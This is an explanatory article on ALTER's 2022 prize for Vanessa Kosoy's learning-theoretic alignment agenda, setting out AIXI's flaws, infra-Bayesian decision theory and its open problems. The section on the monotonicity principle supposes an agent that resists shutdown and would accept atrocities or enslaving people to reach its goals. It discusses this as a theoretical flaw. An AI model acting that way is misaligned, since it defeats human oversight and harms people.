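# The ALTER Prize for Progress on the Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Agenda

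## The prize, its sponsor and the research agenda behind it

The ALTER Prize for Progress on the Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Agenda was an offer of 50,000 US dollars for mathematical work on Vanessa Kosoy's research programme in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli non-profit, announced the prize in September 2022. It promised the money for the best substantial contribution submitted before 1 October 2023, and the winner would also have a chance of a research post. ALTER received one submission, found it insufficient and made no award. Writers who date the prize to 2023 are using the year it closed. The AI Safety Prize for research in Israel, which ALTER (2026) mentions in an update, is a different award.

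David Manheim founded ALTER and was its director when ALTER (2022) announced its launch. The organization grew out of Effective Altruism Israel, the local branch of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It incorporated in March 2022, six months before the offer, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *How FTX’s implosion is costing Israel’s effective altruism movement*. ALTER received a donation of about 288,000 dollars, roughly its annual budget according to the same article, from the charitable arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency firm that collapsed two months into the contest. The prize was about a sixth of that budget. ALTER set the donation aside but kept the prize going, listing it among its plans in January 2023 alongside work on biosecurity, AI policy and a campaign to get Israel to iodize its salt.

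Kosoy wrote the announcement on ALTER's behalf. ALTER's update for the end of 2023 also lists her as a board member. She had spent more than 15 years in software engineering and had turned to alignment around 2016, she and her host said on the podcast AXRP (2021). By then she was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that was among the first to study the risk of human extinction from AI. She told Will Petillo in an interview that her interest began when she happened upon papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, who treated general intelligence as a mathematical object.

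### The case for a theory

Kosoy first described her programme in 2018 and updated the description in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). Its goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. By an agent she means a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make long-term plans. This definition includes humans and would include aliens. She wants it that broad partly because an AI that learns human values has to treat humans as agents.

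Kosoy's main argument is that a proof narrows down where a safety claim can fail. If someone proves that a certain AI design, in a certain mathematical model, acts on its user's values, the real machine may still be unsafe. But if the proof is correct, the conclusion can fail only where one of the stated assumptions fails, and people can examine those assumptions one by one. An informal case for safety is a chain of plausible steps, any of which may be wrong or depend on an unstated assumption. Kosoy draws a comparison with cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday. She says that checking the assumptions of an alignment proof might require knowledge from physics, cognitive science or evolutionary biology.

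She argues that without a theory, nobody can be confident how an experimental result carries over to a new domain, a larger scale or another architecture, though she does not dismiss experiments. She also thinks a theory helps even people who never calculate with it, much as an engineer who knows the concepts of heat and entropy reasons better about engines.

The value of this work depends on whether anyone can connect its assumptions to real systems, and the gap is currently wide. Today's AI systems are deep neural networks, and Kosoy told Petillo that mathematicians have no good theory of why those work. Until someone shows that a network meets the conditions of a theorem about idealized learners, the theorem gives little assurance about the network. Kosoy hopes that others will eventually explain deep learning and that their explanation will fit into her theory. She also points out that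 the algorithms behind the most dangerous future systems may differ from today's.

She also makes a bolder argument, which applies to every open question about agency. If people build an AI that lacks some aspect of intelligent agency they do not understand, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AIs. If the AI has that aspect, nobody knows why or how, and it is probably unaligned, since few possible AIs are aligned. A sceptic could deny that safety requires a powerful AI as a defender, or that trial and error is unlikely to produce an aligned AI, and the argument needs both premises.

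Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but much less sure that it would do so soon enough. In the interview she guessed that AI capable of threatening humanity's existence was several decades away, longer than many of her colleagues estimated. MIRI had by then moved towards outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained for theory.

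### The vocabulary of learning theory

The agenda's basic terms come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and receiving rewards. The definitions here follow Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), which she wrote for newcomers to Kosoy's work. An agent takes an action, receives an observation, takes another action, and so on. The record of actions and observations up to any moment is a *history*. An *environment* is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. A *policy* is a function that takes a history and returns a probability for each possible next action. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every history, and therefore the policy's average reward.

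A *Markov decision process* is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Chess is close to this, since how the players reached a position hardly matters. Gelb proves that treating each whole history as a state turns any environment into a Markov decision process, though usually one with infinitely many states.

The *hypothesis class* is the set of environments that the agent considers possible. *Regret* in a given environment is the average reward of the best policy for that environment minus the average reward of the agent's own policy. It measures how much average reward the agent loses by not knowing the environment from the start. (Gelb uses losses instead of rewards, which only reverses the sign.)

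Gelb's running example is a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. Adding numbers to it shows how regret behaves. Suppose lever A delivers a seed with probability 0.8 and lever B with probability 0.5. A bird that knows this always steps on A, but a bird that doesn't has to try both. Suppose the second bird steps on whichever lever has done better so far, except at square-numbered steps (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), when it tries the other one. Over T steps, it loses a fixed number of seeds on average to early mistakes about which lever is better. Beyond those mistakes, it steps on B about √T times and loses an average of 0.3 seeds each time. The table compares it with a bird that settles permanently on B.

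| Steps | Steps on the worse lever by the learning bird | Regret of the learning bird, in seeds | Regret of the bird that stays on B, in seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300,000 |

The learning bird's regret keeps rising, but more slowly than the number of steps, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and in that sense it has learned. A *regret bound* is a proved upper limit on regret that holds for every environment in the hypothesis class.

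The discussion so far assumes that the truth is in the hypothesis class. When it isn't, the learning problem is *nonrealizable*. Gelb describes a lever that always gives a seed if the bird last visited another lever, and otherwise gives a seed half the time. Suppose the bird has two such levers and considers only hypotheses in which each lever has fixed odds. Under any of those hypotheses, staying on one lever forever is an optimal plan, but it actually yields half a seed per step on average, while alternating yields a seed every step. Over 10,000 steps, a bird that stays on one lever gets about 5,000 fewer seeds than one that alternates. A more accurate estimate of the odds would not help it, because none of its hypotheses describes the levers.

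### AIXI and five problems

Kosoy's starting point is AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could generate. Each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's initial weight. This weighting, the Solomonoff prior, is a formal version of Occam's razor. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations come in and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. Kosoy's agenda is a response to the flaws in this model, which she groups into five problems.

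One problem is computing power. No computer can run AIXI. Limiting the resources of the programs it considers makes the calculation possible in principle, but it is usually still far too slow to be practical. Fast methods exist for Markov decision processes with few states, but a world of ten objects with ten possible states each has ten billion states. These methods also tend not to use Occam's razor. Kosoy is looking for a class of hypotheses that is rich enough to describe the real world and still allows fast planning.

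AIXI also lacks guarantees for particular environments. It does best on average over all the environments it considers, but that doesn't ensure that it will do well in the one people live in. Kosoy wants regret bounds partly because anyone who wants an AI to learn human values has to know that it will have enough information to do so within a reasonable time. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem that if any policies can learn a countable class of environments, then the policies that do best on average also learn it, provided that each environment starts with some positive weight. AIXI gives every environment in its class positive weight, but the class can't be learned because it contains traps, which are irreversible changes that can permanently reduce the agent's reward. The first step required in one environment may be a trap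 in another, so no policy is safe in both.

Even if an environment is assumed to have no traps, an agent can take a very long time to learn to act well in it. Kosoy's example is a terminal that gives a reward only after the agent types the right password. If the password has 20 binary digits, a description of this environment takes about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead, and an agent that knows the password can get from any state to the reward in about 20 steps. But there are more than a million possible passwords, so an agent that has to guess needs about half a million attempts on average, or some ten million keystrokes. A short description and a short route to the reward therefore do not guarantee the small regret bound one would hope for.

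The remaining obstacle to guarantees is nonrealizability. Kosoy thinks it may be a fault in the agent's design, whereas traps and passwords are faults in how guarantees are usually defined. A realistic agent can only use hypotheses it can compute. These are unlikely to include the real world, which contains the agent itself and other agents just as complicated. AIXI has the same weakness, since a world that contains another AIXI is not computable.

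AIXI's rewards depend on its own observations, but a person can care about things she mostly never sees, such as how many people suffer from malaria. The obvious fix is to score each stream of observations by the expected value of the unseen quantity given those observations, but Kosoy objects that this average blends different possible universes, so a guarantee about the average is not a guarantee about the actual universe. Scoring observations also leaves no way to compare two agents' preferences, because if each agent has preferences only over its own observations, they have nothing in common to agree about and "aligned" has no meaning.

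Another problem with AIXI, which Kosoy calls Cartesian privilege, is that an agent designed this way in effect puts itself at the centre of the universe. The programs that AIXI weighs describe its stream of inputs, so a theory counts as simple if it describes those inputs briefly. Physicists instead judge simplicity by how briefly a theory describes the world. Their equations are short when they describe particles or fields, but would be extremely long if they had to give the colour at each point of somebody's retina.

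Finally, AIXI specifies an ideal agent but gives no test for recognizing real ones. Kosoy wants a theory for determining whether a person, an evolved animal or a trained program is an agent and what its goals are. Finding a goal that the system's behaviour serves perfectly is not enough, because any behaviour perfectly serves the goal of behaving in exactly that way.

She keeps one much-criticized part of AIXI, the maximization of expected utility. Critics object that humans have no utility function. She replies that when people learn of their own irrational behaviour, they recognize it as irrational and change it, so it looks more like a limit on their computing power than a fact about what they want.

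### Whether researchers stack

A prize can speed up a research programme only if adding researchers speeds it up. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that in alignment it mostly does not. Researchers "stack", in his sense, if four times as many of them finish the work in about a quarter of the time. He saw that each skilled newcomer with the drive to lead research pursued a new direction, and he named Kosoy as one of several people whose work did not overlap. In his toy model, every programme would succeed after 30 years of study, so starting more programmes does not bring the first success forward.

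Kosoy disagreed in the case of her own agenda. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that it had a variety of "shovel-ready" problems that people could attack in parallel, and gave this as a reason for publishing the overview. She offered the article to the prize's contestants as a resource. It appeared on 19 April 2023, seven months after the announcement, leaving them less than six months to use it.

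The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Soares was talking about people who can lead research, and he allowed that such a leader sometimes finds a person or two who can speed the work along. The only example he named was Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor and works with Kosoy. Kosoy was talking about problems, and an agenda may well contain a dozen separate open questions and still attract almost nobody who is both able to answer them and willing to spend a year on someone else's programme. The long list of research directions in her article supports the claim that there is parallel work to do, but it does not show that people will do it.

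Soares's toy model is also harsher than necessary, because it gives every programme the same fixed duration. If durations instead vary at random, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, the first of ten independent programmes succeeds after three years on average. Perfect stacking would save the same amount of time. But this result is a reason to start new programmes, while the prize asked people to join an existing one.

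### The eight topics

Half of the topics on ALTER's list involve infra-Bayesianism, the part of the agenda that Kosoy and Appel built to deal with nonrealizability. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a single probability distribution to what may happen. An infra-Bayesian agent works in the simplest case with a whole set of distributions, and chooses the policy whose expected utility is highest in the worst case across the set. Readers often take infra-Bayesianism for the entire agenda, which was another of Kosoy's reasons for writing the overview. ALTER reserved the right to add topics during the year and opened with these:

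1. The mathematical properties of Kosoy's definition of intelligence, which uses algorithmic information theory to measure how strongly a policy acts like the pursuit of a goal.
2. Formal models, built on that definition, of how a machine could learn what someone values.
3. Any of the open directions in the article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory whose hypotheses describe the physical universe without giving the agent a special place in it.
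4. Infra-Bayesian logic, a blend of logic and probability theory, and especially its uses in reinforcement learning.
5. The behaviour of learning agents in population games, and how far infra-Bayesianism helps when no agent's hypotheses include the other agents.
6. Conjectures that connect superrationality, the cooperation of players who expect others to reason as they do, with a "thermodynamic" variant of game theory's Nash equilibrium.
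7. The theory of infra-Bayesian agents that can run programs and learn from the results, a setting that Kosoy then called Turing reinforcement learning.
8. A theory of reinforcement learning in environments with traps.

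## Infra-Bayesian problems on the list

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, infra-Bayesian logic and Turing reinforcement learning all build on infra-Bayesianism, so entrants had to learn it before starting on any of them. Kosoy and Appel began publishing the theory in a series of forum posts in August 2020, according to *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of writing on the subject. The theory starts from nonrealizability, the case in which the truth is not among the agent's hypotheses.

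### Why a small agent needs incomplete hypotheses

A simple machine can defeat a predictor that is part of the same world. Suppose a program predicts the binary digits a machine will print, one at a time, and the machine runs a copy of the program and prints the opposite of each prediction. The program is wrong every time. Knowing how the machine works would not help, because to predict the machine the program would have to finish a calculation that includes its own prediction. Similarly, if Alice tries to predict Bob by simulating him while Bob simulates Alice, neither simulation ever finishes.

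To plan with a hypothesis, an agent has to work out what follows from it, and for a world that contains the agent itself this usually takes too much computation. Memory is less of an obstacle, since a few short laws might describe an entire universe.

The agent can still know true things about such a world. Suppose the contrary machine prints a 0 before each digit that it flips. "Every second digit is 0" is then simple, true and useful. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis can't state only this, because it has to give a probability for every digit, including those the agent can't predict. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can consist of *all* the environments in which every second digit is 0. The true environment is one of them, although the agent could never identify which one. A later introduction, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, also motivates the theory with agents that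 do not or cannot consider the true environment possible at the start.

### A coin with uncertain odds

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The infra-Bayesian decision rule, *maximin*, chooses the option with the best worst case over the set. Kosoy and Appel describe maximin as a game against an imaginary adversary, Murphy, who picks the distribution from the set.

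Suppose the agent knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet pays 1 if it is right and 0 if wrong. The agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or toss its own fair coin to choose between them.

| Bet | Expected payoff if heads has probability 0.4 | Expected payoff if heads has probability 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Tails | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
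| Even random mix | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under a single probability distribution, an even mix of two bets is worth exactly the average of the two. Here the average of 0.4 and 0.3 is 0.35, but the mix is worth 0.5. The heads bet is poor if the probability of heads is 0.4 and the tails bet is poor if it is 0.7, and the coin cannot have both probabilities at once. (This assumes that Murphy fixes the odds before the agent's own toss. An adversary who saw that toss first could hold the agent to 0.35.)

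A function is *concave* if its value at a mix is always at least the average of its values at the parts. The worst-case expectation over any set of distributions is concave because it is a minimum of ordinary expectations. For a single distribution it is linear, so its value at a mix is exactly that average.

### Infradistributions

Appel's post "Basic Inframeasure Theory" generalizes credal sets to *infradistributions*. Its Definition 7, which ALTER gave entrants as an example of a substantial contribution, has two equivalent forms.

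One form is a function h that assigns a value to each payoff. A payoff f is a continuous function from possible outcomes to numbers between 0 and 1. The function h must be concave, monotone (raising a payoff never lowers its value) and uniformly continuous (small changes in a payoff have small effects on its value). It must also assign the value 0 to the constant payoff 0 and the value 1 to the constant payoff 1. Ordinary probability distributions are the special case in which h is linear.

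The other form is a set of pairs (m, b). In the pairs that determine the values, m is a probability distribution multiplied by some non-negative factor, and b is a non-negative amount of utility that the agent gets in any case. The value of a payoff f is the lowest total that any pair gives:

E(f) = inf [ m(f) + b ], over all pairs (m, b) in the set

Here m(f) is the sum or integral of f weighted by m. For the coin, the relevant pairs are those in which m is a distribution with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.7, and b = 0.

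Definition 7 requires the set to be non-empty, closed and convex, and the function E to be uniformly continuous with E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1. The set must also contain every pair that could be added without changing any value. This last condition gives each hypothesis one standard form, because two different sets that give every payoff the same value become identical once all such pairs are added. Some of the added pairs have an m that is negative in places and a b large enough to compensate, but in the minimal pairs, which alone determine the values, m cannot be negative anywhere.

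Appel proves a one-to-one correspondence between these sets and functions of the required kind. The proof uses Legendre–Fenchel duality, a standard tool that describes a convex set by the flat surfaces lying below it. With this correspondence, some facts that would take long to check using sets can be proved in a couple of lines using functions.

Much of this had precedents in imprecise probability, where statisticians had studied sets of distributions, and in Shige Peng's book on nonlinear expectations. Appel and Kosoy developed the basics before learning of this work. Appel thought the main new parts were the extra number b, which makes updating consistent, and the link to reinforcement learning.

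### Updating without breaking a plan

A variant of Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem shows what b is for. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent gets a reward of 1. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, bets on red or blue, and gets a reward of 1 if the bet is right.

Before the draw, the agent can plan to bet on red or on blue. The plan to bet on red pays off if the ball is red or yellow. In the worst case there are no yellow balls, so this plan is worth 1/3. The plan to bet on blue pays off if the ball is blue or yellow, which covers 60 of the 90 balls whatever the proportion, so this plan is worth 2/3 and the agent chooses it.

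Now suppose the agent hears "not yellow" and conditions every distribution in its set on that. The probability of red is then between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of blue is between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, red is worth 1/3 and blue is worth nothing, so the agent switches to red. It has abandoned the plan it made for this situation, which decision theorists call *dynamic inconsistency*.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids it by keeping track of g, the payoff the agent would have received if the observed event had not happened. Write f★g for the payoff that equals f if the event happens and g if it doesn't. After the update, the value of f is:

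[ h(f★g) − h(0★g) ] / [ h(1★g) − h(0★g) ]

The subtraction removes the value that the agent could count on even if it got nothing after the event, and the division rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. In the urn example, g is 1, h(1★g) is 1, and h(0★g) is 0 because there may be no yellow balls. Red therefore keeps the value 1/3 and blue keeps 2/3, as in the plan.

Consistency holds in general because only the term h(f★g) depends on f, and this term is the value of the whole plan before the event. The rest of the formula only shifts and rescales that value, so the agent ranks options after the event as it ranked plans before it. In the set form, b stores what the agent would have gained outside the event.

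With a single distribution, the contribution from outside the event cancels and the formula becomes Bayes' rule. An ordinary Bayesian can therefore forget g, but an infra-Bayesian agent has to remember it because the update depends on the payoffs in situations that did not occur. If the denominator is zero, the payoffs the agent could still receive don't affect the worst case, and the update is undefined, much as Bayes' rule is for an event of probability zero. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published the rule in 1993, in terms of preferences among actions.

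### Regret, and the objection to maximin

Many readers object that maximin is paranoid, because an agent that assumed the worst about everything would expect a stroke in the next few seconds and see no point in any plan. Kosoy replies that the agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. Its prior gives weights to many hypotheses, some of which cap the probability of a stroke at a low value. The agent updates these weights on evidence using a close analogue of Bayes' rule.

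For example, suppose the agent betting on the coin also considers a sharper hypothesis, that heads has a probability of exactly 0.7, and gives each hypothesis half the weight. A bet on heads is now worth ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.55. The even mix is still worth 0.5, so the agent bets on heads, as it does whenever the sharper hypothesis has more than a third of the weight.

*Infra-Bayesian regret* measures how well such an agent learns. For a hypothesis H, which is a set of environments, the regret of a policy π is the best reward that any policy could guarantee over the set, minus the reward that π guarantees:

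Regret(π, H) = max over π′ [ min over μ in H of E(reward of π′ in μ) ] − min over μ in H of E(reward of π in μ)

If H contains a single environment, this is ordinary regret. If the agent's regret grows more slowly than time for every hypothesis in its class, and the real environment belongs to H, then the agent's average reward per step is eventually at least about as high as the best guarantee that H allows. No hypothesis has to describe the world completely. For example, Gelb's bird always gets a seed when it switches levers. It could hold the hypothesis that this is the case and assume nothing about what happens if it stays at the same lever. Alternating between levers then guarantees a seed at every step.

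The guarantee can be weak. If the coin really lands heads 70% of the time, an agent with only the vague hypothesis earns 0.5 per bet and has no regret, while someone who knew the odds would earn 0.7. Adding the sharper hypothesis to the class closes this gap, because a regret bound for that hypothesis requires the agent's average earnings to approach 0.7. Kosoy's reply answers the charge that the agent is paranoid, but it makes the agent's performance depend heavily on which hypotheses are in the class. In 2022 nobody had a class that was both rich enough for the real world and practical to compute with.

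One reader of Appel's post suggested studying other rules, such as Leonid Hurwicz's, which weighs the best case against the worst. This change would require rebuilding much of the theory, since the worst-case rule makes h concave.

Agnostic reinforcement learning, as *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls it, is a more conventional way to handle nonrealizability. The agent accepts a loss at each step in proportion to the distance between the true environment and its closest hypothesis. Kosoy shows that infra-Bayesianism can reproduce this guarantee by starting from a single environment and letting Murphy replace it with any other, while giving the agent a bonus b equal to the distance between the two. She names physicalism and a treatment of Newcomb-like problems as results that she did not see how to obtain with the alternatives.

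### Newcomb-like problems

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing 1,000 dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. An agent that treats the contents as fixed takes both boxes and usually leaves with 1,000 dollars. The problem doesn't fit the usual definition of an environment because the predictor reacts to the agent's policy, while an environment is usually defined as reacting only to the agent's past actions.

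An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can include one environment for each policy that the predictor might have foreseen. If the agent departs from that policy, the environment sends it to *Nirvana*, a fictitious state with an enormous reward. Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never picks one in which the prediction fails.

| Policy | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes | Worst case |
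|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | 1,000,000 | Nirvana | 1,000,000 |
| Take both | Nirvana | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The method breaks down when the agent has little chance to show that a prediction is wrong. Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is stranded in a desert, and a driver rescues only people she predicts will pay her in town. Say she is right 99% of the time, and that death is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. Paying is really worth 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396, and refusing is worth 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. But Murphy can pick the environment in which the driver expects a refusal. A hitchhiker who would pay then reaches town, and Nirvana, only 1% of the time. If Nirvana is worth 1, the value of paying drops from 0.396 to 0.01. That is still above 0.005, but a small change to the story would reverse the choice. With a perfect predictor, even an infinitely good Nirvana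 doesn't help.

Kosoy and Appel therefore restrict the method to problems that satisfy *pseudocausality*, which means roughly that the outcome must not depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Kosoy defends the restriction by arguing that an agent must discard a hypothesis if it observes something impossible under that hypothesis, because otherwise it could never learn.

One critic objected that Nirvana merely crosses out the inconsistent cases by hand, so the theory returns what the modeller put in. Kosoy answered that a more general version of the formalism works without Nirvana, and that the formalism should be judged mainly on learning. In some repeated Newcomb-like games, an ordinary reinforcement learner fails to reach the best reward, but an infra-Bayesian one provably reaches it if the game is pseudocausal. A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an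 explanatory post, asked why an agent shouldn't keep Bayesian beliefs and choose a whole policy in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends. The first point in the reply was realizability. Choosing a policy in advance solves many of these puzzles, but it gives no guarantee to an agent whose hypotheses are all false.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Appel published their article on infra-Bayesian physicalism in November 2021 as an answer to AIXI's Cartesian privilege. Because AIXI's hypotheses describe its own inputs, a theory of physics needs a *bridge rule* that locates the agent in the universe and translates physical states into inputs such as camera pixels. Kosoy and Appel think this rule probably takes more bits to write down than the laws of physics.

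Bridge rules also distort what the agent believes. "Everything changes once the camera goes black" is a short hypothesis for AIXI, so covering the camera would leave it seriously unsure how the world works. A powerful being in another universe might exploit the agent by running simulations of it at a place that is easy to describe. The agent would then conclude that it was probably in a simulation, and might do what the being wanted.

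A physicalist hypothesis instead covers both what programs output and what state the physical world is in. For a finite list of programs, a *computational universe* y assigns an output to each one, and the agent is uncertain about y because it has not run them all. The hypothesis is an infradistribution over pairs (y, x), where x is a physical state.

The *bridge transform* uses this hypothesis to determine which programs the physical universe runs. Its output covers triples (y, α, x). The new element α is a set of computational universes, including y, that the computations in the physical world do not distinguish from one another. The physical world is running a program if that program has the same output in every universe in α. If the output varies across α, the physical world is not running the program, or at least not fully.

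Definition 1.1 admits a distribution over triples if it meets two conditions. First, y must always belong to α. Second, suppose a rule replaces each computational universe y with another. For any such rule, once the cases where the new y falls outside α are discarded and α is ignored, what remains must still be compatible with the original hypothesis. The second condition reflects the idea that if the physical world contains no trace of a program's output, changing that output should leave the physical state just as credible.

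For example, a single program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the two outputs. The physical world is a screen whose display depends on the output as follows.

| Display | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Part common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

If the world is not running the program, swapping the output must not change what the screen shows. Only the common part, which adds up to 0.5, meets this condition, so the transform allows a probability of at most 0.5 that the program is not running. If the screen always showed the output, there would be no common part and the program would certainly be running, whereas if the screen ignored the output, the program might not be running at all.

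The construction needs infradistributions because the question of whether the universe runs a program only makes sense for an agent that is uncertain about the program's output and has no probabilities for it. If the agent gave each output a probability of one half, a rule that turned every 0 into a 1 would contradict the hypothesis whatever the screen showed, so every program would count as running.

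With the transform, the agent can locate itself in the universe by checking which inputs its own source code runs on. The universe may contain no copies of it, one copy, or many. The agent can also care about things it never observes, because its loss function, which measures how bad an outcome is, depends on which computations the universe runs. These preferences carry over when the agent changes its theory of the world, for instance from one about trees and people to one about atoms. This requires the philosophical assumption that everything of value is a computation. As a check, Kosoy and Appel prove that in an ordinary environment with no simulations of the agent, the physicalist loss agrees with the usual one.

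### The monotonicity principle

The main difficulty comes from the words "at most" in the screen example. The transform can establish that the universe runs a program, but never that it does not, because a closer look might always reveal a computation nobody noticed. This causes a problem for a worst-case agent.

Suppose a computation amounts to somebody's suffering, and the loss is 10 if the universe runs it and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case always includes it, so the loss is 10 whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to prevent the suffering. By contrast, the agent can make sure that a pleasant computation runs. The agent therefore behaves as if no computation had negative value. Kosoy and Appel call this the *monotonicity principle*, meaning that the world is never worse when the universe runs more computations. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome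 and extra copies of itself can never hurt, which makes it harder to get the agent to accept being shut down.

The article calls this "an odd state of affairs" and suggests that perhaps perfect physicalists must obey the principle and humans aren't perfect physicalists, that the formalism may be wrong, or that people should perhaps accept the consequences. Kosoy and Appel also argued that the practical damage might be small. An AI that served a user's values under this restriction would go wrong when it had to choose between the end of everything and something worse, and by then much would already have gone wrong. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some of them terrible. They saw little incentive for that with a single user, but with several users, the AI might compromise by giving Alice a separate world that contains atrocities against Bob.

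Kosoy later found that the principle also rules out some other safety proposals. In debate, for example, two AIs argue against each other, and each one's loss function is the negative of the other's. If both functions satisfy the principle, they must be constant, so neither AI has a reason to prefer one outcome over another.

A mathematician who had spent three and a half months on a fellowship mentored by Kosoy criticized the principle in a mostly negative review in February 2023. The reviewer wrote that a physicalist agent would create a hell in exchange for an ice cream, because the ice cream has positive value and the torment counts for nothing. Kosoy's best answer was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell takes up room that the agent could use for a heaven. The reviewer replied that such an agent might still enslave everyone on Earth if that got its probes to distant galaxies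 a little sooner. This seems right, because the lost room gives the agent a reason to avoid pointless suffering but not suffering that helps it reach its goals.

In a follow-up, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, the reviewer argued that the problem arises in infra-Bayesianism generally, given certain reasonable extra assumptions. If so, avoiding physicalism would not be enough to escape it. In 2025, long after the contest, Kosoy proposed a way to remove the principle.

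An entrant in 2022 could also have chosen from about a dozen other directions in the article. Kosoy and Appel had proved basic properties of the bridge transform but no regret bound, so nobody had shown that a physicalist agent learns faster than AIXI, a hope that partly motivated the theory. The published theory covered only finite sets and a finite time span, and it had no counterpart of the Solomonoff prior. The article also left open how to handle quantum mechanics. A year after publishing the article, Kosoy wrote that she had spent most of her time on regret bounds for simpler infra-Bayesian problems and had made little progress on these questions.

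### Infra-Bayesian logic

In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is locked" corresponds to the set of things that are locked. Infra-Bayesian logic replaces this set with an infradistribution, so a statement can involve probabilities and also leave some things unspecified.

Credal sets for a coin give a simplified picture. "Heads has a probability of at least 0.4" corresponds to one set of distributions, and "heads has a probability of at most 0.7" to another. "And" corresponds to the intersection of the two sets, which is the set in the betting example. "Or" naturally corresponds to the smallest convex set that contains both, and here the rules differ from those of ordinary logic. Suppose A puts the probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.2, and B puts it between 0.6 and 0.7. "A or B" then covers everything from 0.1 to 0.7, including 0.45, which satisfies neither A nor B. It includes 0.45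 because someone who picks at random between a coin of each kind can produce heads 45% of the time.

ALTER asked in particular for applications to reinforcement learning, where logic is appealing because it can describe a large world briefly. A single formula can cover a huge number of states, for instance that any locked door stays locked unless someone turns its key, and can leave open what happens to everything else. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists the logic among the candidates for a language of hypotheses that is both rich and practical. The logic suits infra-Bayesian versions of Markov decision processes because their central ingredient is a rule that gives an infradistribution for the next state.

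Kosoy wanted the logic to be higher-order, meaning that its formulas could generalize about properties and functions as well as individual objects. In April 2023, seven months into the contest, she wrote that technical difficulties still left its semantics incomplete. The semantics is the rule that gives every formula a meaning, in this case an infradistribution. A first-order version, which generalizes only about individual objects, had a complete semantics but seemed less natural for reinforcement learning.

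Kosoy also saw hints that the simplest, propositional version might be easier to compute with than classical propositional logic, though she described the matter as unclear. Easier computation would be a considerable advantage because checking whether a classical propositional formula has a solution is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also solve thousands of other hard problems. An entrant who chose this topic might have had to complete the definition of the logic before proving anything about reinforcement learning with it.

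### Turing reinforcement learning

Turing reinforcement learning gives the agent a computer. Besides acting in the outside world, the agent can run any program and observe the output. For example, a safe might lock forever after one wrong code, and the agent might know that the code is the ten digits of pi starting at the millionth. The agent can't learn the code by trial and error, but it can calculate the code without risk.

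Such an agent has beliefs about programs it has not yet run. Kosoy's example in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses lambda terms, the expressions of a minimal programming language. A complete description of the mathematical facts lists, for every pair of terms, whether the rules of calculation can turn one into the other. The agent's belief is a distribution or infradistribution over such descriptions, and it may link them to events in the outside world. The topic belongs to infra-Bayesianism because no computer can produce the true description, which makes the problem always nonrealizable.

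The agent can also express its beliefs about the outside world as beliefs about programs. "The world is a random draw from the Solomonoff prior" is a short statement about computations, although nobody can compute that prior. An agent with this hypothesis can run programs and use the results to improve its plans, without calculating the prior in advance. Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no lasting damage, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most of the facts about computation that it needs, even in a world with traps. She thinks it could arguably improve its own learning algorithm in the same way. She later renamed the subject *metacognitive agents*, because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment without traps.

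One problem on the prize's list was to work out the theoretical properties of this setting. Nobody knew which prior over computations to use, how many programs an agent would have to run to find good plans, or whether it could find them in a reasonable time. Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, an earlier theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, deals with related problems, but Kosoy thinks it leaves key questions unanswered.

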